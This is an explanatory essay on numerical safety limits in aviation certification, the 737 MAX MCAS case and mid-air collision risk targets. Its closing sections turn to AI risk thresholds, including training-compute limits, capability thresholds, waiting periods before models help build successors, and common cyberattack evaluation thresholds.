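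If two failures together could cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer now has to show that more protection would be impractical. It also has to keep the chance of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000 or less, and the chance of the other to about 1 in 100,000 per hour. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* introduced the same limits in Europe in 2020.

The American rule also requires manufacturers to put the necessary maintenance checks in a mandatory section of the aircraft's instructions. Like the 72-hour limit on reactor repairs, these checks are easy to verify. An inspector can do so from a logbook.

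Engineers normally leave the chance of a software mistake out of these calculations. Manufacturers instead follow a development process that becomes more rigorous as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. Under the industry standard DO-178C, software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives for planning, review and testing, compared with 26 if the failure would be minor.

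The other is the chance that the crew makes a mistake. Nuclear analysts assign this a number, such as the 1 in 20 in the example of the reactor's failed water supply. The FAA considers such estimates infeasible for pilots. The analyst may assume that the crew succeeds if they would recognise the problem and could deal with it without an excessive workload.

### What the regulator can do

A manufacturer can't sell a new model for airline service until the regulator approves the design by issuing a type certificate. If a danger emerges later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict the aircraft. It can also ground every aircraft of the type.

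The FAA grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013, after batteries overheated on two of the aircraft in less than two weeks. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight-hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000, so the observed rate was at least 200 times the estimate. The FAA did not have to prove that the aircraft exceeded any numerical limit before grounding them, and it let them fly again that April once Boeing had redesigned the battery installation.

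In the earlier condition for compliance, q × F ≥ g, the penalty F can be enormous because grounding stops sales of a whole model. The chance of detection, q, is harder to keep high because the FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who know the design far better than FAA staff do. The FAA often can't fully judge what the engineers have built, so it has to judge whether they are trustworthy, which Downer (2009), in *Watching the Watchmaker*, calls regulating "the social in lieu of the technical".

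### Nobody can test for one in a billion

An engineer who wanted to be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours would have to run it for about 3 billion hours without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing a single copy would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. The aviation limit of one in a billion per hour is ten times looser, but 10,000 copies would still need about 11 years to produce one failure, which would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

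Correcting faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the common faults show up first and the remaining ones are increasingly rare. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from tests of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times as long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from similar data on six programs and found that exposing the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

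Backup hardware helps less if a single cause can disable every part at once, as with the reactor's two pumps. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer 2009) opens with a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines in June 1982 after flying into a cloud of volcanic ash.

Programs can fail together even if different teams write them. Suppose three programs each give a wrong answer once in a million runs, run once a second, and decide by majority vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that the system fails about once in 100 million hours if the errors are independent, but could fail as often as once in 100 hours if they are not. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Nobody can test for long enough to show that such shared failures are as rare as aviation requires.

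Littlewood and Strigini still think that one in a billion is a meaningful target, because it corresponds to a plausible aim for a fleet. They object to treating compliance with a development standard as proof that a system has met the target. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complain that others have cited their work to defend this practice on the grounds that no better proof is possible. They would prefer regulators to admit how limited their confidence is. A regulator could also set a less demanding limit for a system's first years and openly defend it as a political decision about acceptable risk.

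Such claims have spread beyond aviation. The same article reports that the protection system proposed for the UK EPR reactor was allowed to fail at most once in a billion demands, a requirement a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. Strigini (2025) notes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims of this kind are often wrong, and that this can happen without any bad intent.

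Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can't establish the reliability required for avionics, but questions whether software has to be that reliable. One reason for doubt is that manufacturers correct faults once they are discovered. A fault that would cause a crash every two years might then cause one crash over the fleet's life instead of fifteen, but only if someone identifies the fault and acts on it before a second crash.

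### Why airliners are reliable anyway

In *Rational Accidents*, the sociologist Downer accepts that jetliners have demonstrably become reliable enough to crash very rarely, but argues that tests and models can't, in principle, rule out hidden errors well enough to deliver that reliability.

Downer attributes this mainly to experience. Manufacturers change their designs slowly, so most of what goes into a new airliner has already flown for millions of hours in older ones. Investigators study accidents and near misses in detail, and the industry fixes the problems they find. On this account, the calculations made before certification don't explain the safety record. They look accurate because they cover designs that engineers already understand well.

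The FAA gives the calculations more credit, attributing the record to fail-safe design combined with engineering judgement and calculation. Nobody has certified a comparable fleet without the calculations, so we can't tell from the record how much they add. They probably help just by making designers look for combinations of failures and add backups.

Experience can also test part of the original derivation. If the world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, a rate of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for all system failures together would mean five severe accidents a year. Investigators would soon notice if the true rate were ten times higher, but they could not check the limit for a single failure condition this way.

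Downer's explanation implies that a new design is less well understood the further it departs from older ones. It is hard to know when a change is small enough for the old experience to apply.

### How Boeing classified MCAS

Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967. The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, had larger engines mounted further forward, and this made the nose more likely to rise in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s, Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

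Boeing classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" failure. The rules allow a major failure to occur as often as once in 100,000 flight hours and to result from a single fault. Indonesian accident investigators later pointed out that this classification also meant Boeing did not have to analyse the failure with a fault tree.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within about four seconds and, if the problem persisted, switch off the motor that was pushing the nose down. Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that these tests did not simulate the sensor fault, which would also set off several other warnings. According to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session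 and called the result "catastrophic".

Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6, but left the classification unchanged. Boeing had a financial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots.

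### Between the two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots pulled the nose back up more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive that reminded pilots of the existing procedure for a stabiliser moving by itself but didn't mention MCAS. In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a software fix, the fault would cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's life of roughly 45 years. According to the House committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly.

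The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected the reminder to protect passengers while Boeing rewrote the software. But 15 crashes in 45 years is an average of one every three years, which would make the chance of a crash in the next three months about 8 percent. The chance at that point would have been lower than the average implies, because the fleet was still much smaller than it would become. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, when new satellite data showed that the flight had followed a path similar to Lion Air's.

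### Did the number fail?

By then the fleet had flown very roughly a million hours. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS on three flights, including one the day before the Lion Air crash, when an extra pilot in the cockpit helped the crew recover. Three failures per million hours is well within the limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major failure, but about 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

MCAS therefore met the limit for the class in which Boeing had placed it. Boeing never applied the one-in-a-billion limit to this failure, so the limit itself didn't fail. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the single-failure rule would have prohibited relying on one sensor, without any need to calculate a probability.

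Most of the error came from the assumption about pilots. If a sensor fault triggers MCAS three times in a million hours, the crash rate stays within one per billion hours only if crews fail to recover at most once in 3,000 times. If they fail once in 100 times, as the FAA's analysts reportedly assumed, the crash rate is 30 times the limit.

Still, this doesn't fully excuse the system of limits. Classifying a failure as major rather than catastrophic changes its permitted frequency by a factor of 10,000, far more than any plausible change to the one-in-a-billion figure would. The company that made this choice stood to save money by picking the lower class, and the FAA had delegated much of the review to that company's employees.

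The FAA's decision not to ground the aircraft after the first crash was a separate mistake. Its analysts had produced an alarming estimate, but no rule required the agency to ground an aircraft when an estimate reached a certain level, so officials could decide that the interim risk was tolerable. The kind of precommitment discussed earlier might have prevented this, though it would also have led to some unnecessary groundings.

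### What changed afterwards

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree. It normally activates only once each time the nose rises too steeply, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator. The grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion. In 2021 the company agreed to pay another $2.5 billion to defer prosecution on a charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA about MCAS.

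Congress passed a law in December 2020 that tightened certification. As Congress instructed, the FAA emphasises in its 2024 guidance that manufacturers should clearly document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots would respond. Manufacturers should also consult pilots and human factors specialists about whether crews will recognise a failure and respond in time. If crews might not, the manufacturer has to consider what would happen and may need to change the design. In the guidance, the FAA still doesn't ask for a probability of crew error.

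Even a perfect classification would not have prevented the next serious failure. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. Nobody died, but Downer's *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* calls it "a very close call", since the seats beside the hole happened to be empty. The NTSB found that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. Certification calculations assume that the manufacturer builds each aircraft to the approved design, so they didn't cover missing bolts.

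The FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks. It also capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, then raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's production lines. The cap is a proxy threshold, and its value is no less arbitrary than one in a billion, but the FAA can check compliance by counting aircraft.

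## How do states share one limit on mid-air collision risk?

Aircraft that meet every design standard can still collide, and preventing this is mainly the job of the states that control the airspace. A long flight may cross the airspace of a dozen states. Many states measure collision risk against the same number, the target level of safety set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. The target is at most 5 fatal accidents per billion flight-hours from collisions in each dimension of separation (vertical, sideways and along the route). A collision counts as two accidents, one for each aircraft, so the target allows one collision per 400 million flight-hours in each dimension.

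### Where the 5 in a billion came from

Planners derived targets like this from the long fall in aviation's accident rate. According to Brooker's *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges* (2007), they fitted a curve to past accident rates, extended it to a future "design year", and divided the resulting rate among the kinds of accident.

In an invented example, the rate is 1 fatal accident per million flight-hours and halves every ten years. Planners who choose a design year 20 years away get a rate of 2.5 per 10 million flight-hours. If they allot 6 percent of this to collisions at cruising height and divide that share equally among the three dimensions, the limit for each dimension is 5 per billion. Choosing a design year ten years later would halve that limit to 2.5 per billion. Brooker acknowledges that the process requires a value judgement, for example about how fast safety should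 improve.

States used several versions of this reasoning in the 1980s, when they studied whether aircraft could safely fly closer together vertically. According to ICAO's *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012), most states projected accident rates forward to about 2000. Others calculated how many years would pass between collisions and adjusted the target until the interval seemed long enough. The proposed targets ranged from 1 to 10 in a billion, and the states agreed on 2.5 in a billion.

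That figure covered only technical errors, meaning errors in how accurately aircraft hold their height. In 1997 the states around the North Atlantic added an overall target of 5 in a billion, which also covers mistakes by pilots and controllers. Planners had earlier used 20 in a billion for sideways separation over the same ocean.

A related European target shows how much rounding can go into such a number. Spriggs (2017), an engineer, recalls in the mailing-list post *A different Historical Question* that analysts took a historical accident rate, applied an improvement factor and cut the result to 2.31 accidents per 100 million flights. They then assumed a 90-minute flight and rounded up to 1.55 per 100 million hours.

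Experts have also disputed the targets. In *Radar Inaccuracies and Mid-Air Collision Risk*, Brooker (2004) argued that the target for aircraft under radar control was too cautious and proposed 1 in a billion.

ICAO lets regions agree on their own overall target for vertical separation, so they could have chosen different numbers. Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific all adopted 5 in a billion. By then that figure had the advantage of precedent, and ICAO's guidance pointed to it.

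### The collision-risk model

Mid-air collisions are so rare that counting them can't show whether an airspace meets the target. Brooker found only two among the 89 fatal accidents to commercial jets in the previous decade. Analysts instead estimate the risk with a model that the British mathematician Peter Reich published in 1966, which multiplies the likelihoods of the things that have to go wrong for two aircraft to collide.

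Suppose two aircraft fly towards each other on the same route, one assigned a level 1,000 feet above the other. They collide if errors bring them to the same height and they are also close enough sideways to touch as they pass. In simplified form,

fatal accidents per flight-hour = P × H × K

P is the probability that two aircraft assigned levels 1,000 feet apart are at the same height. H is the number of times per flight-hour that an aircraft passes directly above or below another at the next level. K is a factor, based on relative speed, that adds the chance that the two drift into each other while passing.

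ICAO's reference case assumes that an aircraft passes 2.5 others per hour in the opposite direction, and that 5.8 percent of these passes involve a sideways overlap. H is therefore 2.5 × 0.058, or 0.145. ICAO's figures for the size and speed of aircraft make K about 1.04. If P is 1.7 in 100 million, the risk is

0.000000017 × 0.145 × 1.04 = 2.6 in a billion

This matches the technical target of 2.5 apart from rounding. Aircraft flying in the same direction pass each other much more slowly and have longer to drift together, so K rises to about 2.7.

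More accurate navigation can increase the risk of collision. The 5.8 percent figure is based on aircraft straying from the centre of their route with a standard deviation of 0.3 nautical miles. If satellite navigation halved that, two aircraft on the same route would overlap sideways about twice as often, roughly doubling the risk. States would then have to reduce height errors or the number of passes to stay within the target.

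### From 2,000 feet to 1,000

Altimeters work by measuring air pressure, and they become less accurate at higher altitudes. In 1960 aviation authorities therefore doubled the vertical separation between aircraft above about 29,000 feet, from 1,000 feet to 2,000. ICAO admits that the authorities based the choice of 29,000 feet less on evidence than on how high aircraft flew at the time.

By the 1970s the rule had become expensive. The National Bureau of Standards (1976), a US government laboratory, noted that demand to fly at these heights was growing and fuel prices had soared. Returning to 1,000 feet of vertical separation would provide 13 usable levels between 29,000 and 41,000 feet instead of 7, and let more aircraft fly near their most efficient height. Earlier attempts to make this change had failed mainly because nobody had a clear method for assessing the risk.

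In 1982 Canada, Japan, the United States, the Soviet Union and four western European countries began studying the question with collision-risk models. They had to show that aircraft could hold their height well enough to keep P at or below 1.7 in 100 million. In December 1988 an ICAO panel concluded that this was feasible, provided aircraft met a new equipment standard and someone monitored them. The change took effect first in the North Atlantic, in March 1997, and in the rest of the world by 2012.

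P is hard to estimate directly, so ICAO translated it into four limits on the height errors of all the aircraft in an airspace taken together.

| Size of height error | Largest share of errors allowed |
|---|---|
| More than 300 feet | 2 in 1,000 |
| More than 500 feet | 3.5 in a million |
| More than 650 feet | 1.6 in 10 million |
| Between 950 and 1,050 feet | 1.7 in 100 million |

Each aircraft also needs approval from a national authority. It must have two systems that measure its height, a device that holds that height automatically, an alarm that goes off if the aircraft leaves its assigned level, and a transponder that reports its height to controllers.

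The crew and the controller may both miss a faulty altimeter, because the transponder reports the same wrong height. Regional monitoring agencies so measure the aircraft's true height independently, with precision radar or satellite positioning, and compare it with the true height of the assigned level that day. An aircraft fails if its altimeter system is wrong by 245 feet or more, or if its total height error reaches 300 feet. Before acting, the agency allows for error in its own measurements.

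The agency reports a failure to the operator and the national authority, which can suspend or revoke the approval. After a repair, the operator is expected to have the aircraft measured again. According to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), the agencies for North America and the Pacific identified 278 aircraft with large altimeter errors between 2016 and 2026, and 27 of these aircraft were still under evaluation.

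The Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR (2005) estimated that, with 1,000-foot separation in African airspace, the collision risk from technical faults such as altimeter error would meet its target, but the overall risk would exceed its own. NLR called for significant measures to reduce the risk, and African states did not adopt 1,000-foot separation until 2008.

### Who meets the target now

Monitoring agencies estimate the risk from human mistakes using reports of large height deviations, in which an aircraft is 300 feet or more from its correct level. They consider how long each deviation lasted and how much traffic was nearby, then add the technical risk. The table gives ICAO's estimates of vertical collision risk for 2025, in fatal accidents per billion flight-hours.

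| Airspace | Technical | Operational | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific | 0.09 | 7.96 | 8.05 |
| Japan | 0.35 | 2.86 | 3.21 |
| Australia and neighbours | 0.10 | 2.10 | 2.20 |
| Indonesia | 0.15 | 2.03 | 2.17 |
| South-East Asia | 1.36 | 0.46 | 1.82 |
| South Asia and Indian Ocean | 1.03 | 0.11 | 1.14 |
| China | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Only the Pacific exceeded the target of 5, almost entirely because of operational errors. It also exceeded the target in 2024, when PARMO, the region's monitoring agency, counted 90 large deviations totaling 880.5 minutes, or about one hour at the wrong level for every 130,000 hours flown. Collisions are still unlikely because the Pacific is fairly empty. With nearly 2 million flight-hours a year, the 2025 estimate implies one collision about every 130 years, compared with every 200 years at the target.

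Aircraft kept flying 1,000 feet apart over the Pacific because exceeding the target for collision risk leads to an investigation and fixes rather than a ban. After one aircraft spent 64 minutes at the wrong level, engineers changed the air traffic control software and controllers received refresher training. On the busy routes between Hawaii and the North American mainland, most deviations happened because one control centre told the next about a change of level late or not at all. Controllers there began using a tool that displays possible conflicts, and the estimated risk fell from 15.1 to 6.4 in a billion. Honolulu is due to get a new control system in 2027.

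Similar handover errors occur elsewhere. Malaysia's aviation regulator, CAAM, warned airlines and controllers about them in *Elevated Risk of Mid-Air Collision at Airspace Boundaries in RVSM Airspace* (2025). Japanese and Philippine controllers have met regularly since December 2022 to reduce these errors, and recorded only one in handovers from Manila to Japan in 2025.

The estimates are only as accurate as the reports they are based on. The Pacific recorded one deviation of any kind, vertical or horizontal, for every 7,800 flight-hours in 2025, while South-East Asia recorded one for every 46,000. Part of that difference may be real, but a region that reports its mistakes diligently will look more dangerous than one that doesn't. The Middle East's monitoring agency, MIDRMA, puts the region's risk well below the target in *MID RVSM Safety Monitoring Activities* (2026), but complains of incomplete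 traffic data.

Neighbouring states can partly check each other, because two control centres handle the same aircraft at a boundary. In 2025 South Korea's Incheon centre reported 37 deviations in the relevant airspace at its boundary with Shanghai, and Shanghai confirmed 29 of them. South Korea and China now exchange such reports directly, so that each can investigate before the other deletes its recordings.

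### Why this limit is easier to share

Adopting 1,000-foot separation gave states more capacity and saved their airlines fuel, so states had a reason to accept the monitoring that came with it. A state that kept the old rule would have had fewer flight levels, and aircraft would have had to change altitude at its borders. In the reactor example, by contrast, a stricter limit mainly costs A money.

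Under a fixed target, states may use further improvements in the accuracy of height measurement to fit in more traffic instead of lowering risk. Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues calculated in *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (2025) that aircraft using satellite-based height measurement could theoretically fly 500 feet apart vertically and still meet the target by a small margin. They warn that collision-avoidance equipment and the jamming of satellite signals would be obstacles.

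The aircraft standard is also unusually easy to enforce. An agency can measure a height error of 245 feet without estimating the probability of a collision. Controllers can keep an unapproved aircraft out of the levels where 1,000-foot separation applies, or keep other traffic 2,000 feet away from it. Most jets burn more fuel at lower altitudes, so exclusion costs the operator money every day and the enforcer little. An approval from one region is normally valid in all the others, which gives operators more reason to keep it.

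Enforcement still has gaps. Military aircraft that don't meet the standard can use the airspace if controllers segregate them from other traffic. Agencies also need to share information about unapproved aircraft, because an operator excluded by one country might try to fly in another. Europe planned to extend its list of restricted aircraft from 10 participating countries to 15 in summer 2026.

States whose controllers make mistakes, or whose authorities don't report them, are much harder to penalise, because closing their airspace would also hurt everyone who flies through it. The monitoring agency for much of Asia has received no data from Afghanistan since August 2021 and no deviation reports from Myanmar for 2025. The agency proposed keeping Afghanistan on a regional list of deficiencies and adding Myanmar.

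## Are AI developers coordinating on numerical limits?

AI developers and governments have begun to use some of the same numbers, but hardly any of these set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Most are thresholds for proxies of risk, such as the amount of computation used to train a model. A company that crosses one usually has to do more testing or reporting, and can then carry on.

AI companies face much the same problem as A and B. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to help develop tools to "pace" AI development, which means slowing it deliberately when safety work needs time to catch up. thezvi reprints the letter in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety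 slowdown* describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma.

### Why so few AI limits are probabilities

A nuclear analyst starts by naming the outcome to prevent and listing what could trigger it. Nobody can make a complete list of triggers for a general-purpose AI model, because people use it for tasks as different as homework and hacking. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have no agreed method for estimating the risks of such models. The EU's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it.

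Most companies instead use capability thresholds. These describe something a model might be able to do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if the model can do it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, used criteria adapted from industries like aviation and nuclear power to score the policies in which 12 companies set out such thresholds. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without giving any way to measure severity.

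A risk threshold would state the limit directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest one form: an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of damage by more than Y percentage points. They recommend that companies choose values for X and Y, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

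In a hypothetical example, a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Its analysts think that five groups attempt one each year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. A model that tripled each group's chance would add 2 in 10,000 per group, or 1 in 1,000 across all five, which is the limit. The company would then look for a test result that corresponds to tripling, such as how often novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help, and use that result as its capability threshold. But if 50 groups are trying, the same threshold allows ten times the intended risk.

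Koessler and colleagues still see several advantages in writing down the risk limit. A company that has done so can't as easily decide that an alarming estimate is acceptable after all. It can also replace its safeguards with better ones, because it has committed to a result rather than a method. But a company that must stay below a number has a reason to produce low estimates, as reactor operators do when they dispute the colour of a finding. Someone also has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safeguards and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

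### What experts want from a threshold

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked 166 experts how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The researchers ran the survey with the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
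| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | 1.46 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| There should be a single threshold for training computation | −0.53 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts cared much more about verification than about whether thresholds should be quantitative, which almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed with. The experts disagreed most over whether to base any thresholds on training computation. Those from private companies tended to oppose using it to pick out models for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others tended to support this (0.79).

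Schuett and colleagues did not ask the experts in their survey whether thresholds are a good idea, and acknowledge that the questions may have implied that they are. The experts also answered in autumn 2024, when models were far less capable than they are now.

Officials and company staff discussed the same question with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit in 2025. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, some participants warned against copying those industries' probabilities because AI systems are new, change constantly, have little accident history and serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

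The reply is right that Farmer drew his curve in 1967, eight years before the first study of a power reactor's overall risk, so a lack of data is a poor reason for refusing to propose a limit. But the reply doesn't address the other differences. Reactor analysts could concentrate on one outcome, core damage, and a reactor they studied would still be running decades later. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were each releasing new models every four to six weeks, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up*. At that pace, a developer would have replaced a model by the time analysts finished studying it thoroughly.

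Analysts may manage with less precision. Jackson and colleagues describe a method that adapts probabilistic risk assessment to AI, in which analysts place each risk in a broad band and write out their assumptions. The NRC's colours are also broad bands, and inspectors find them useful despite arguments over cases near the boundaries.

### The numbers in use

While probabilities remain so uncertain, lawmakers and companies have turned to things they can measure or define more easily.

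| Number | What it measures | A way round it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Computation used in training | Get more capability from less computation | European Commission |
| 10^26 operations | Computation used in training | The same | California's attorney general |
| 50 people or $1 billion | Harm from one incident | Promise little in the company's own safety policy | State authorities |
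| 14 days | Wait before a new model helps build the next | Label the work as safety research | Anthropic itself |
| 60 to 90 days | The same wait | The same | Nobody yet |

**Training computation.** The EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing systemic risk and gives their developers extra duties. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26. Both are round numbers close to the largest training runs of 2023. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold but below California's. President Biden had used 10^26 in a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California's lawmakers still adopted the number later that year. As with the figure of 5 in a billion for mid-air collisions, precedent gave them a reason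 to choose it over equally good alternatives.

A common rule of thumb for training computation is 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the model) × the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A developer that trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 16 trillion tokens uses 9.6 × 10^24 operations and stays under the EU's limit. Training on 17 trillion tokens would exceed the limit, though the model would not be noticeably different.

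A developer can also stay under the limit while building a more dangerous model. Some participants in the OECD's public consultation pointed out that cleaner data improves a model without any extra computation. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year, performance that takes 10^25 operations today will take only about 10^24 in two years. More computation after training can also improve a model's performance. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which models made up to 59 percent more progress on a simulated cyberattack when they could process ten times as many tokens during the attempt.

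Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using computation only as a first filter, to decide which models need a closer look. It suits this purpose because a developer can forecast it before training starts and an outsider can check it, much as a nuclear inspector can check a 72-hour repair limit. A mistake in either direction also does fairly little harm when crossing the limit leads only to more scrutiny.

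SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk partly by whether an incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Fifty has no more justification than 40 or 60. The bigger gap is that the definition sets no maximum probability, so a company can't use it to judge whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an incident is too high. It also counts each incident separately, so a thousand cyberattacks that each did $2 million in damage wouldn't qualify, even though they would do $2 billion in total.

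California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, but only for breaking the safety policy that the company itself published, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

These figures are nevertheless becoming standard. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill in October 2026 with almost the same figures. Under that draft, the government could have asked a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The FRONTIER Act, another federal proposal, also builds on the California and New York definitions. But as thezvi points out in *AI #179 Part 2*, the Act doesn't require companies to keep catastrophic risk below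 any stated level.

**Waiting periods.** Companies increasingly use their newest models to help build the next ones. If models eventually did this without human help, known as recursive self-improvement, they might advance faster than people could check them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to make future ones more capable. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and may lengthen it.

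Amodei's reason is that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. This supports having some wait but doesn't justify a particular length, such as 14, 60 or 90 days. The length still makes a considerable difference. Suppose a company needs 100 days to build each new model with the previous one's help, and keeps working with an older model during the wait. If the older model allows half the speed, the company loses half the waiting time, so the cycle grows by 7 percent with a 14-day wait and by 30 to 45 percent with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

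Anyone with a dated log of the model's activity could check compliance. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic exempts work on safety, alignment and security, and itself decides which work qualifies. Much research could plausibly go in either category, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases, but Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic has not said that anyone will check the 14 days.

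### A common threshold for every company

Even companies that worry about the same danger have set incompatible thresholds for it. Anterola and colleagues compare how three of them dealt with the risk of cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm a model is likely to cause. Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyberattacks.

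The difference mattered in April 2026, when researchers ran both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified the model as high-risk and added safeguards. Mythos completed it in 6 of 10 without triggering any threshold. Anthropic still held Mythos back from the public for about four months, according to Tech Trenches, but nobody outside the company could have predicted that decision from its published policy.

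In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues proposed common minimum thresholds that every company could measure in the same way. A model reaches the lowest threshold for cyberattacks if it completes a simulated attack even once, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt. They prefer this to a success rate such as 5 percent because the difference between no successes and some is harder to dispute. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so the threshold also marked a real change in what models could do.

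This is a natural limit, but testers still have to choose arbitrary numbers to apply it. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row and so staying below the threshold. With 50 attempts, that chance falls to 8 percent. The number of attempts therefore determines how capable a model can be before it is likely to cross the threshold. Anterola and colleagues want testers to fix this number and the token budget in advance, so that a company can't adjust them after seeing the results.

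To show why the threshold matters, they also estimate the harm in dollars. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the damage per success, then subtract the damage that would have occurred without AI. Under their main assumptions, giving the public access to a model like Mythos would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. Safeguards would have to cut that exposure to about 1.5 percent of its original level to bring the extra harm below $1 billion a year.

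The calculation is too uncertain to serve as a limit itself. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves. It also leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. For these reasons, they base the threshold on the simulated attack, so the threshold would stay the same even if the dollar figures changed.

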